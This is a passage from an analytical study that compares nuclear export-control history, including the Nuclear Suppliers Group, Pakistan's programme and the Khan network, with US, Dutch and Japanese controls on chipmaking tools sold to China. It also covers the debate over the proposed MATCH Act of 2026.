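Chinese factories bought lithography machines in unusual numbers between the announcement of each restriction and the next. China's share of the machines that ASML sold, by number of units, was:

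| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immersion DUV | 26 percent | 45 percent | 70 percent |
| Dry lithography | 36 percent | 52 percent | 64 percent |
| All lithography | 29 percent | 44 percent | 59 percent |

China's 59 percent share of units in 2024 corresponds to only 36 percent of ASML's revenue, because EUV machines are expensive and none go to China. After the Dutch government restricted the newer immersion machines in late 2023, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. The NXT:1980i can make 7-nanometre chips with multiple patterning, though with more waste.

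The House committee calls this stockpiling. That is accurate only if the buyers wanted the machines before they needed them, but an NXT:1980i is also a sensible purchase for a factory making 28-nanometre chips. If the buyers had merely brought orders forward, sales should have dropped sharply afterwards. ASML's machine sales to China fell in 2025, but only from about €8.9 billion to €8.1 billion. The factories were probably both expanding and still preparing for stricter rules.

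Buying machines before a control takes effect permanently weakens the control for those machines. Suppose a company plans to buy five scanners a year for three years, and a ban takes effect after the first year. Without warning, the company gets five scanners, but if it learns of the ban early and has the money, it may buy all fifteen in the first year. The ban then affects only spare parts, servicing and later expansion. This would explain why the Dutch government gave only one day of notice in September 2024 before it began requiring ASML to get Dutch permission to sell the NXT:1980i to China.

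### American licences and exemptions

When the United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it said it would presume denial of licence applications only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. It would consider all other applications case by case. Most chipmaking tools work for several generations of chips, so few are uniquely required for the newest. The House committee obtained figures on licence applications by two toolmakers, which it does not name, for sales to SMIC and its affiliates.

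| | First toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | Second toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

Officials approved 57 percent of all these applications, and 85 percent of those they either approved or denied. The second figure overstates how often companies were allowed to sell, because a company whose application is returned without action cannot make the sale either. The data do not show what the licences covered or what the goods were worth. The committee thinks the approved tools were very likely not for advanced chips. But by 2023 SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei, and it could have moved a general-purpose tool between production lines.

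A second group of American exemptions benefited foreign companies with factories in China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department gave Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, a year's permission to keep equipping their Chinese plants. A year later it made the permission open-ended. In August 2025 it announced that the permission would end on 31 December, and it then replaced it with annual licences. These exemptions let advanced equipment into China, but not to Chinese-owned companies. Without them, South Korea would have lost the use of factories that produce a large part of the world's memory chips.

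The third exemption was for the allies' own toolmakers. The United States exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from its December 2024 rule on foreign-made chip tools. ASML and Tokyo Electron could therefore keep selling many unlisted tools to customers that Lam and Applied Materials needed a licence to supply.

### Classifying the cases

| Sale | Seller's relevant commitment when it made the deal | Class |
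| --- | --- | --- |
| French reprocessing plant for Pakistan, 1974 | None | Lawful gap |
| French work at Chashma, August 1978 to late 1979 | Safeguards on the plant; "restraint" | Lawful gap, doubtful |
| West German compressors for India, 1975 | None | Lawful gap |
| Centrifuge parts for Pakistan, late 1970s | Trigger List, which omitted them | Lawful gap |
| French fuel for Tarapur, from 1982 | Safeguards on the fuel | Lawful gap, doubtful |
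| Chinese fuel for Tarapur, until 1998 | None to the group | Lawful gap |
| Russian fuel for Tarapur, 2001 | Full-scope safeguards | Defection |
| Russian fuel for Tarapur, 2006 | Full-scope safeguards, with an exception for safety | Defection, doubtful |
| Sales to India under the 2008 waiver | Terms of the waiver | Exception |
| First Chinese reactor at Chashma | None to the group | Lawful gap |
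| Second Chinese reactor at Chashma | Agreed in outline before China joined | Exception |
| Later Chinese reactors in Pakistan | Full-scope safeguards | Defection, doubtful |
| ASML's and Tokyo Electron's unlisted tools for restricted companies | Secret promise of January 2023 | Lawful gap, doubtful |
| American tools for companies not yet listed | American law, which allowed them | Lawful gap |
| NXT:1980i machines bought before September 2024 | No Dutch licence requirement | Lawful gap |
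| Licensed American sales to SMIC | American rules, which provide for licences | Exception |
| Tools for foreign-owned factories in China | The same | Exception |

The French work after August 1978 comes close to a defection, since Jacomet had told the Americans that the contract was over. France misled its partners about how complete the break was, but it did not violate a rule. Jacomet had declined to give an official assurance, the plant was under an inspection agreement, and "restraint" was too vague a word to forbid work on a building.

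The group's rules in 1982 allowed France to supply fuel for Tarapur, so the group did not need to grant an exception. The supply counts as a lawful gap only if judged by the American law of 1978, whose purpose it defeated.

Russia's second delivery and China's later reactors both raise the question of whether a seller can decide for itself that an exception applies. The group left members to apply the guidelines through their own laws, so Russia and China could say that the judgement was theirs. But an exception has to come from the rules or from a decision of the group, because no sale could ever be a defection if sellers could grant their own exceptions. Nearly all the members who took a position had already rejected Russian fuel for Tarapur in 2001, and China has never produced the text it relies on. Both cases are better described as defections, though this is more certain for the Karachi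 reactors than for the third and fourth at Chashma.

Some of the sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron may count as defections by the Dutch and Japanese governments, if the secret promise not to backfill covered them. The House committee evidently did not know whether it did, since it recommended that the secretary of state assess whether the two countries were complying with their arrangements. The companies obeyed their own countries' laws, so "lawful gap" is the safer label until someone publishes the terms of the promise.

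American licences also only partly fit the definition of an exception. Every member of the nuclear group had to consent to the waiver for India, but the Netherlands and Japan had no vote on licences for sales to SMIC. But the American rules expressly provided for these sales, and officials approved them one at a time.

### Defections and permitted sales compared

None of the clear or probable defections was secret. Other governments knew about the Russian fuel and the Chinese reactors well in advance, so they did not face Stigler's problem of detecting a hidden sale, but they had no punishment they were willing to use. The hidden parts of the trade were Khan's theft and SGN's help with New Labs, a smaller reprocessing plant near Rawalpindi. Spector thinks the French government may not have known about SGN's help.

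Permitted sales did more than defections to loosen the nuclear controls. Russia's fuel went to two inspected reactors that had previously run on American, French and Chinese fuel. The reactors China supplied are inspected too, and nobody has shown that they have produced plutonium for weapons. New Labs and Kahuta had no inspectors, and Pakistan equipped Kahuta largely with goods that the suppliers had not thought to list. The 2008 waiver opened almost the whole nuclear market to India, while Russia's defection had supplied one power station.

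The defections may have had a larger effect on expectations. After 2001 every member knew that Russia had ignored the objections of nearly all the others and lost nothing, and China could take that into account before 2010. The effect on China is hard to measure, because China also had the waiver as a precedent. The United States had persuaded the group to exempt its own strategic partner two years before China supplied Pakistan, so it was in a poor position to object. The timing suggests a link but does not prove one, since China had been building reactors at Chashma since 1993.

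There is no proven defection in the chip case. That may be partly because the promises are secret, and outsiders cannot find a breach of terms they have not read. Not all of the $38 billion was leakage, because much of it paid for tools to make older chips, which the three governments chose not to restrict. The clearest leaks are the $5 billion of sales to companies already on a list, Lam's sales to factories that were listed soon afterwards, and the immersion machines that Chinese buyers acquired before September 2024. These sales were large enough to matter, and none required a company to break its own country's law.

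The United States was a source of exceptions in both cases. In the nuclear case, it voted for the inspection agreement on the French plant, found India a new supplier of fuel, promised spare parts that its own law barred and led the campaign for the waiver. In the chip case, it licensed sales to SMIC and exempted the Korean factories and the allied toolmakers. Some of these decisions had benefits: French fuel kept inspectors at Tarapur, and exempting the Dutch and Japanese toolmakers made it easier for their governments to go on cooperating. In several instances, the United States also gave up more than its partners did. It stopped supplying Tarapur while the group's rules still allowed it to continue, and its toolmakers cut their sales to restricted Chinese companies while ASML and Tokyo Electron increased theirs. But American exceptions tend to spread further than those of other countries.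 Russia was the only member selling to India when it broke the rule, whereas France and the others could also sell after the United States had the rule waived.

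## American pressure on the other suppliers

Other suppliers watched what the United States allowed itself and also had to consider what it might do to them. Washington influenced their sales in four ways. It used persuasion to change a government's view of its own interest, as when American officials showed France new evidence of Pakistan's intentions in 1977. It pressured buyers into withdrawing their orders. It pressured suppliers by linking a sale to something else the selling government wanted. It also claimed direct legal reach over the goods themselves, so that a foreign exporter needed American permission whatever its own government thought.

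| Method | What Washington needs | Nuclear exports | Chipmaking tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | Evidence or arguments that the supplier believes | Intelligence on Pakistan, shown to France in 1977 | Talks before the understanding of January 2023 |
| Pressure on the buyer | Something the buyer values more than the purchase | South Korea, 1975–76 | Little that would move China |
| Pressure on the supplier | Something the supplier's government or industry needs | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, 1978 | The deadline in the MATCH Act |
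| Direct legal reach | American parts, technology or material in the good | Consent rights over American fuel | Foreign direct product rule |

Pressure on the buyer has an advantage where suppliers are substitutes, because a buyer that gives up the purchase makes all their decisions irrelevant.

### South Korea's French reprocessing plant

President Park Chung-hee began to explore nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from South Korea. By 1975 his government had contracted for a small reprocessing plant with SGN, the French company that was also working for Pakistan. The sale did not break any rules. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 and was willing to have the plant inspected, and Elliott and Lodal expected the London guidelines to permit the sale.

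In the second half of 1975 the American ambassador in Seoul, Richard Sneider, asked the South Koreans to drop the plant. They refused, and in December he warned them that it endangered nuclear cooperation and, less directly, the whole security partnership. South Korea wanted American loans and Westinghouse equipment for its second power reactor, Kori 2, and about 40,000 American soldiers helped defend the country against the North.

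Washington pressed the suppliers at the same time. Canada, which was about to sell South Korea a power reactor, made the sale depend on Seoul giving up reprocessing. France told the Americans it would accept a cancellation if its company got compensation. Seoul abandoned the purchase from France in January 1976, and American officials then offered it more help with civil nuclear technology.

France could give way easily because South Korea had cancelled the order. France therefore avoided breaking a contract or admitting that it had yielded to the Americans, its main worries over the sale to Pakistan. But American pressure on a buyer depended on how much the buyer needed the United States. In August 1976 Kissinger offered Pakistan attack aircraft if it would give up its own French plant, and the United States later cut off aid. Pakistan persisted, since it had no American garrison to lose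 and neighbouring India had recently tested a nuclear device.

The pressure had to continue even in South Korea. Seoul reportedly reopened talks with France in 1978, and President Carter raised the matter with Giscard d'Estaing. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly separated plutonium in 1982, but the amount was less than a gram, so the earlier intervention had still stopped the part of the programme that could have supplied a bomb.

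### What the 1978 Act demanded of partners

Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act on 10 March 1978. It set conditions for nuclear trade with the United States, and several of them applied to friendly governments that already had agreements with Washington:

- Countries without nuclear weapons had to accept full-scope safeguards if they wanted American nuclear exports to continue. The Act gave them up to two years.
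- Buyers needed American consent before they reprocessed American-supplied fuel or passed it to another country.
- The president had to renegotiate existing agreements to include the new conditions.
- The United States would stop nuclear exports to any country that afterwards agreed to supply a reprocessing plant to a non-nuclear-weapon state, unless the transfer belonged to an international arrangement that Washington had joined.

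The last condition targeted suppliers. If West Germany signed another contract like the Brazilian one, it could lose American nuclear goods for its own industry. The president could waive this penalty, which covered only agreements made after the Act and so did not affect the 1975 contract.

An American agreement with Euratom, the European nuclear community, let its members reprocess American fuel without American consent. The United States stopped issuing fuel licences in April 1978 because Euratom had not agreed in time to renegotiate. It resumed in July, after the Europeans had agreed to talk. The talks did not produce a new agreement until 1995, and presidents renewed Euratom's exemption from the consent requirement every year in the meantime.

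Such renewals weaken a threat. In the earlier model, a supplier that puts little value on restraint had to face a penalty of 19 to forgo a sale worth 10. If it sees only a 50% chance that Washington will carry out the threat, the penalty has to be 38. European governments had good reason to think the odds were lower, because a cutoff would also have hurt American fuel sales and upset allies whom Washington needed for other purposes.

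The consent rule was the nuclear equivalent of legal reach over foreign goods. It applied to American uranium even in plants that contained nothing else American. The rule affected Japan in 1977, before the Act, when Japan wanted to start a reprocessing plant at Tokai using fuel from American-supplied uranium. The plant was in Japan and Japanese-owned, but Japan's existing agreement with the United States required American approval to reprocess that fuel there. Carter disliked the plant but agreed that September to let it operate for a limited period. Refusing would have left a close ally with an idle plant and a strong reason to buy its uranium elsewhere.

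### How the fuel lever weakened

In the early 1970s the United States enriched nearly all the uranium used in reactors outside the Communist countries. A government that angered Washington risked losing fuel for its reactors. Washington could have used this dependence to press suppliers as well as buyers, since West Germany and other exporters of nuclear equipment also ran reactors at home.

American leverage weakened partly because of Washington's own decision. In mid-1974 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped taking new long-term enrichment orders because it had committed all its capacity. Utilities planning reactors for the 1980s suddenly had to look elsewhere. The Soviet Union was already selling enrichment to Western Europe, Urenco was building centrifuge plants, and France had founded the Eurodif consortium with several partner countries.

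Eurodif's plant at Tricastin started production in 1979. Its full capacity was 10.8 million separative work units (the industry's measure of enrichment) a year. A large reactor needs roughly 120,000 units a year, so the plant could supply about 90 reactors. By the time the Act's full-scope condition took effect, a utility that disliked American terms had several alternatives.

The United States had thus become one of several suppliers a customer could turn to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it refused a customer with probability 0.95. If it were the only source, the customer would go without fuel with the same probability. With three other sources, each refusing with probability 0.5, that probability falls to 0.95 × 0.5³, or about 0.12. This example explains why Elliott and Lodal thought in 1975 that Washington had too little leverage over Paris and Bonn.

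The 1978 Act gave utilities another reason to switch to European suppliers. If a company bought half its enriched fuel from the United States and half from Eurodif, the American consent rule applied only to the American half, so each order it moved to Europe reduced American control over its used fuel. The tighter rule benefited those who had already switched, but it probably did not cause the shift by itself. Europeans had invested in enrichment before Congress passed the Act, and they also wanted the industry and the jobs.

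### How American law attaches to a Dutch or Japanese machine

China did not depend on American protection, so pressing the buyer was not a promising way to control chipmaking tools. The suppliers did depend on American technology. Suppose ASML wants to ship an immersion machine from Veldhoven to a factory in Shanghai. Its lawyers would have to check several possible grounds for an American claim:

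1. They apply the 25 percent de minimis rule, counting only the American parts that would themselves need a licence for China.
2. They apply the foreign direct product rules, which can also reach a machine from a plant whose main equipment came from controlled American technology.
3. They look at the chips in its control electronics. Some product rules cover a machine because it contains a chip that someone made with American tools or designed with American software.
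4. They check the machine's type, the customer and the country of export, because each product rule applies only to certain combinations of these and may exempt some countries.

The third ground is very broad. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply chipmaking tools to factories all over the world, and American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence dominate the software for designing chips. Almost any modern machine contains a chip made with these tools or designed with this software. American law can therefore apply to an etching machine made in Japan by Japanese engineers because it contains a controller chip worth a few dollars.

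Washington can also restrict exports of the components directly. If ASML needs a light source from Cymer's factory in California, the United States can license that export on condition that the finished machine does not go to China. This works even if Dutch courts reject American jurisdiction over a Dutch machine, because the part starts out in the United States. Washington has more leverage over EUV machines than over DUV machines, because only ASML's American subsidiary makes EUV light sources, while the Japanese company Gigaphoton also makes DUV light sources. The Dutch government already withheld licences for EUV machines, so the dispute is about DUV machines, where the American component is easier to replace.

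A government also needs a way to punish those who ignore its legal claims. ASML employs thousands of people in the United States and has customers and suppliers there, so American authorities could fine it or bar others from supplying it with American goods. They would have much less leverage over a company with no American business and no American parts.

### The rule of December 2024 and its exemption

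In December 2024 the Commerce Department issued two product rules for chipmaking tools and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. One rule covered certain advanced tools going anywhere in China. The other covered a wider range of tools going to selected companies on the list, including factories that the United States linked to advanced chipmaking. Either rule could apply to a tool because of a chip inside it. The department also removed the 25 percent threshold for covered tools that contained American chips.

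The exemption covered 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. American toolmakers have factories in some of these places, so the rules stopped them from avoiding American licences by supplying China from those factories.

The United States claimed authority over machines made by ASML and Tokyo Electron, then exempted them. The exemption rewarded the Dutch and Japanese governments for controls they had already adopted and reminded them that the United States could withdraw it. This implied threat carried little risk because nobody had to test the American claim in court or in a diplomatic dispute. But the exemption also preserved the licensing gap that American companies complained about.

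The Dutch and Japanese lists of 2025, which repeated American thresholds almost exactly, came into force after the exemption. This timing is weak evidence that the threat helped, because both governments had been extending their lists since 2023, and officials must have started preparing such technical entries well before December 2024.

### The MATCH Act as introduced

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would turn this implied threat into a deadline. Representative Baumgartner, a Republican from the state of Washington, introduced it on 2 April 2026. Its original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), starts with a list. Within 60 days of enactment, American agencies would have to name the tools and factories they wanted to control. The tools had to include:

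- everything in the field that already needed a licence for all of China;
- every immersion DUV machine, whatever its overlay;
- tools for very cold (cryogenic) etching, for depositing cobalt, and for making the vertical connections between stacked chips;
- the other tools and components in three entries on the American control list, unless the agencies decided to leave some out.

The general test was whether China or another "country of concern" made a comparable tool in high volume. Controls on these tools would be countrywide, so an immersion machine for a factory making old 28-nanometre chips would face the same policy of denial as one for an advanced factory. Existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's, would be exempt from the countrywide controls.

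A second control applied to particular customers and extended much further down the supply chain. Allies would have to refuse to supply listed factories with any item that American law could cover. The list would include factories making advanced chips, anything that Huawei, Hua Hong or certain other Chinese chipmakers had ever owned, and all Chinese toolmakers. Toolmakers were included to keep American and allied components out of the machines with which China hopes to replace ASML's and Lam's.

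Allies would have 150 days to adopt these controls or others with the same practical effect. American agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking verifiable steps towards full alignment. After that, the United States would control exports from each country that had not complied. If Japan complied and the Netherlands did not, for example, only the machines from the Netherlands would need American permission, and Washington could lift the requirement once the Dutch complied. The law would expire after five years.

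The bill also set the de minimis threshold at zero, so $1 of controlled American parts would bring a machine under American rules. A machine without American parts could still fall under those rules because of its chips, which the bill presumes were designed or made with American technology unless the exporter shows otherwise.

Servicing was defined equally widely, to include repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. The policy was to deny it to listed factories. Lithography machines need frequent adjustment and spare parts, so this provision would affect machines that ASML sold lawfully years ago. No Dutch or Japanese list change since 2023 had tried to restrict servicing for all the equipment in a factory.

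### How the text changed on its way into the defence bill

Members of Congress try to attach other measures to the annual defence bill because it is very likely to become law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Baumgartner offered in June, would add a revised MATCH Act to the House bill. Many of the changes had already appeared in April in a substitute text for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

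| | Introduced text, April 2026 | Version offered to the House defence bill, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First list of tools and factories | 60 days | 90 days, in consultation with allies |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licensing policy | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing listed factories | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required |
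| Immersion machines | All, by name | All, apparently, through a changed list entry |
| Cryogenic etching, cobalt and stacking tools | Named | Not named separately |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named, with affiliates and partners | Not named |
| De minimis threshold | Zero | Zero |
| Notice to foreign companies | None specified | Letters to chief executives |
| Expiry | Five years | Five years |

The June text is milder about time and licences. Its presumption of denial allows occasional approvals. The operative clause on servicing only requires a licence, but a later clause obliges officials to certify that they judge servicing applications "under the same standard" as exports. Officials could read this as a presumption of denial for repairs too, so ASML could not count on permission to maintain its machines.

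The June version is stricter in two respects. The American agencies would have to restore their controls if an ally weakened its own "through licensing administration policies or practices". This would apply if the Dutch government kept a strict list but quietly granted more licences. The Commerce Department would also bypass foreign governments and write to the heads of their toolmakers about the companies' legal duties and the penalties.

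The longer deadline affects whether allies could comply. In 2023 the Netherlands took 177 days from its minister's announcement to the start of the new controls, and Japan took 114 from draft to enforcement. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the original text would give them until 30 May 2027 and the June text until 28 August. They could extend their lists in that time. Controls based on what a Chinese factory makes would be harder to adopt, because the Dutch regulation has no such rule and does not name China. The phrase "the same practical effect" might let the Dutch government impose them through licensing decisions instead.

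A long deadline also risks letting Chinese factories stockpile tools. They bought ahead of earlier restrictions, and under the June text they could have up to 300 days to do so again. If American officials extend the deadline, both versions require them to describe how they are preventing stockpiling. But the officials have few means of stopping a lawful Dutch sale before the new controls apply.

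### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, and 19 Republicans and nine Democrats co-sponsored it, according to the AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* reported that the managers of the Senate's defence bill would include it, along with two measures on AI chips. In late August, three right-leaning groups urged House leaders to keep all three measures in the final law, according to Chalfant's *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (2026). Their appeal suggests that the House version did not already contain the measures.

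*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their defence bills by mid-October. The two chambers still had to agree on one text. In November, Stanciuc, citing the Senate sponsors, gave the deadline for allies as 150 days, so the more lenient House timetable may not survive.

According to the latest report, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026), published on 7 December, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was cutting short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington. Congress was due to vote later that month, while Republicans still controlled both houses. Sjoerdsma had said in November that talks were going well, but allegations of Chinese espionage connected with Nvidia had since led to new demands to keep chip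 technology from China.

### The sponsors' case and the Dutch reply

Supporters of the bill, such as the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), point out that American toolmakers face tougher rules than Dutch and Japanese ones, and that Chinese buyers use front companies to get around controls on named customers. Countrywide controls would address both problems. The House Select Committee on China also recommended the bill in a report on Chinese chipmaking, according to its *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

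The sales figures support much of this diagnosis. ASML and Tokyo Electron sold more to restricted companies as American companies sold less, and Lam's business moved to factories not yet listed. A ban on immersion machines for all of China would stop both shifts. It would also block machines for car chips and other ordinary products, which the three governments had deliberately left uncontrolled. The sponsors can answer that an immersion machine in an old factory can make advanced chips later, but a wider ban makes the suppliers give up more for each advanced chip it prevents.

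Dutch ministers mostly argue about who decides. Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the country "will not be dictated to", according to Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. In December he said that Dutch companies decide for themselves which countries they export to. That overstates their freedom, since his own ministry requires licences for advanced machines and has kept EUV machines from China for years. The argument about the government's authority is stronger, because a Dutch minister must justify export controls to the Dutch parliament and under European law, and neither has authorised an American agency to set the threshold.

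The Dutch response grew louder as the vote approached. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Rob Jetten as calling the bill "extremely unwise" and reports that the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, rejected extraterritorial measures during a visit to Beijing. The Chinese state owns the outlet and has an interest in showing the allies divided, but the account fits what Dutch ministers said at home. The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill might undermine the technological lead it is supposed to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Jetten then announced his own appeal to Congress, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported.

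These efforts are all lobbying, and possible countermeasures remain vague. Some Dutch politicians want European measures to protect ASML, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), an industry report reposted on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Sjoerdsma said the cabinet was working with Brussels and preparing for the bill to pass, but did not explain how. The European Union has two obvious instruments. Its Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign laws, and the EU could add the MATCH Act to the list. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows tariffs and other trade restrictions against a country that uses economic threats to change European policy. The MATCH Act would come close to that definition because it would give allies a deadline to change their export rules.

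Neither the Blocking Statute nor European tariffs would help ASML much in the short run. Under the statute, the company might have to break either European or American law, and China's decrees could add a third conflicting demand. Tariffs would punish the United States without restoring ASML's access to American components. They might still be useful as a threat before Congress votes, when some members can change their minds.

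### Pax Silica and Japan's quieter position

The Netherlands also tried to show that it would cooperate without being forced. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI and to reduce reliance on Chinese technology. According to Darroch, the government hoped to reassure Congress that it was a reliable partner. The NL Times reported in *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) that Dutch ministers were in Washington that month over the bill, for the second time in a short period, and that Sjoerdsma left his talks irritated.

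Pax Silica has not led to an exemption so far. It could still help in negotiations on the bill's final text, since the bill lets American officials give more time to an ally that is taking concrete steps. But the pact covers cooperation in general, while the bill calls for specific controls on specific machines. A member of Congress who wants ASML to stop selling immersion machines would have no reason to accept the pact as a substitute.

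Japan signed Pax Silica too, and the MATCH Act would set it the same deadline. Public opposition has come mainly from The Hague and Brussels. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Japan has reasons to object less publicly. It relies on American forces and is in a dispute with China over Taiwan. And if Dutch lobbying weakens the bill, Japanese toolmakers benefit without their government having to argue with Washington.

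Japanese interests in the bill are also mixed. Nikon would lose less from a ban on immersion machines if the ban also bound ASML, its much larger rival. Tokyo Electron has more to fear from the controls on whole factories, because it competes with Lam and Applied Materials in tools that Japan does not list. Washington would find a joint Dutch and Japanese refusal harder to overcome than a Dutch one alone, but it can make a joint refusal less likely by offering Tokyo better terms.

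### Does coercion tighten control or drive out American parts?

If the United States claims control over a machine because of its American parts, the toolmaker can replace some of those parts. The financial benefit depends on how much American content the rule allows. Under the 25 percent rule, a $100 million machine with $30 million of controlled American parts would be covered. Replacing $6 million of them with Japanese or European parts would lower the share to 24 percent and put the machine outside the rule. If the new parts cost $1 million more per machine, a company that sells 20 such machines a year to China would spend $20 million a year to protect $2 billion in annual revenue.

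At a threshold of zero, that small change achieves nothing. The company would have to replace all $30 million and find chips designed without American software and made without American tools. Few if any suppliers could provide such chips for a whole lithography machine. The MATCH Act therefore removes the incentive for partial redesign, which a company could manage in a year or two. Companies would still have a strong incentive to stop using American technology entirely, but only a company or government with a great deal of time and money could do so.

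American law can reach foreign goods through their parts, as happened with satellites. After the United States tightened its controls on satellite technology in 1999, the French-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space developed satellites that it marketed as free of controlled American components, and China bought some of them. This worked for several years. European industry had removed most of the American content, but American authorities then found that some parts from an American supplier had needed licences, and by 2013 the company had given up the product line. A lithography machine has far more parts than a satellite, so its maker would find it harder to be sure that none of them fell under American controls.

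Once Eurodif was running, a utility could leave the American nuclear fuel system by signing a different contract, because its reactors could use uranium enriched at either Tricastin or Tennessee. ASML cannot leave the American system by changing suppliers, except perhaps for some parts of its DUV machines, and Japanese alternatives would help only as long as Japan did not follow American rules as well.

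American coercion is thus likely to reduce sales of immersion machines to China if Congress passes the bill and the administration enforces it, but neither is certain. Presidents spent years waiving the 1978 Act's demands on Europe. The present administration has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, which makes it harder to persuade the Dutch that older lithography machines are too dangerous to sell there. If American officials grant extensions and accept loose claims of "practical effect", the law could produce less restraint than the quiet alignment of 2023 to 2025.

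The damage to American leverage would appear more slowly. Suppliers that now share draft control lists with Washington could become less willing to do so, and European governments could pay for alternatives to American components, even unprofitable ones. The law's five-year expiry limits this effect somewhat. Developing a new light source and qualifying it for mass production could take most of that time, so ASML might prefer to comply and wait. It would have more reason to start developing one if it expected Congress to renew the law or use the same method for something else.

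## How buyers built their own, and how much delay the controls bought

American pressure can at best make every supplier refuse. A buyer can still make the item itself, or buy parts below the controlled level and assemble them at home. Both take time and money, so controls may preserve a chokepoint for years before it fails. The delay is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how long the same buyer would have taken to build the same item in an open market.

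### Pakistan's second route

Pakistan started its weapons programme in 1972 and first sought plutonium, so it ordered the French reprocessing plant. A. Q. Khan gave it another route when he came home from the Netherlands in 1975. Besides the stolen centrifuge designs, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), he had parts taken from the Dutch engineering company that had employed him and lists of companies that made components for an enrichment plant. According to *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Koch 2014), Pakistan enriched uranium to a low level in 1978, produced highly enriched uranium in 1983 and had a bomb that an aircraft could carry by 1986.

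A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium gas at roughly the speed of sound. The heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, so the gas closer to the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant connects hundreds or thousands of them. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, less than a twentieth of what a large power reactor needs in a year. A plant far too small to fuel one reactor could therefore make material for a bomb every year. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) cites the physicist Scott Kemp's estimate that such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million.

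Khan's buyers ordered centrifuge parts separately. Special steel parts, magnets and electrical gear could pass through export controls where a complete machine would have raised suspicion. The Carnegie Endowment compares these controls to a filter, with officials choosing which components to control and how fine to make the mesh. When Britain restricted inverters in 1978, Pakistani buyers ordered inverter parts in Canada instead.

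Pakistan could also ask many companies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. If each manufacturer independently refuses with probability 0.95, the probability that all refuse is 0.74 for six manufacturers and 0.05 for 59. These figures exaggerate the buyer's chances, because the count describes a later market than Pakistan's and manufacturers in the same country answer to the same licensing office. A centrifuge plant also needs every kind of part, so blocking the supply of one component could in theory have stopped the whole plant, but only if Pakistan could neither make that component nor design around it.

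Pakistan did some of this with Chinese help. Kroenig (2009) reports in *Importing the Bomb* that between 1981 and 1986 China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design, and that Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. This help gave Pakistan experience that it could not get by buying equipment.

### The Khan network

By the 1980s Khan knew which companies would sell and how to split up an order. A Carnegie Endowment chronology describes this knowledge as the foundation of his later business. Pakistan and Khan's network passed centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002, by Kroenig's dating. Libya also received a bomb design.

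The A.Q. Khan network put some of its production in countries with weaker export controls. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, found that Malaysia and South Africa had not applied nuclear export controls adequately. South Africa belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group by then, but Malaysia did not and had no general law on such exports until 2010. Malaysian law therefore largely did not cover a company there that made centrifuge parts, while others in the network broke their own countries' laws. According to a review in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Nuclear Black Markets* found that tighter controls on transfers between states had led buyers to private suppliers.

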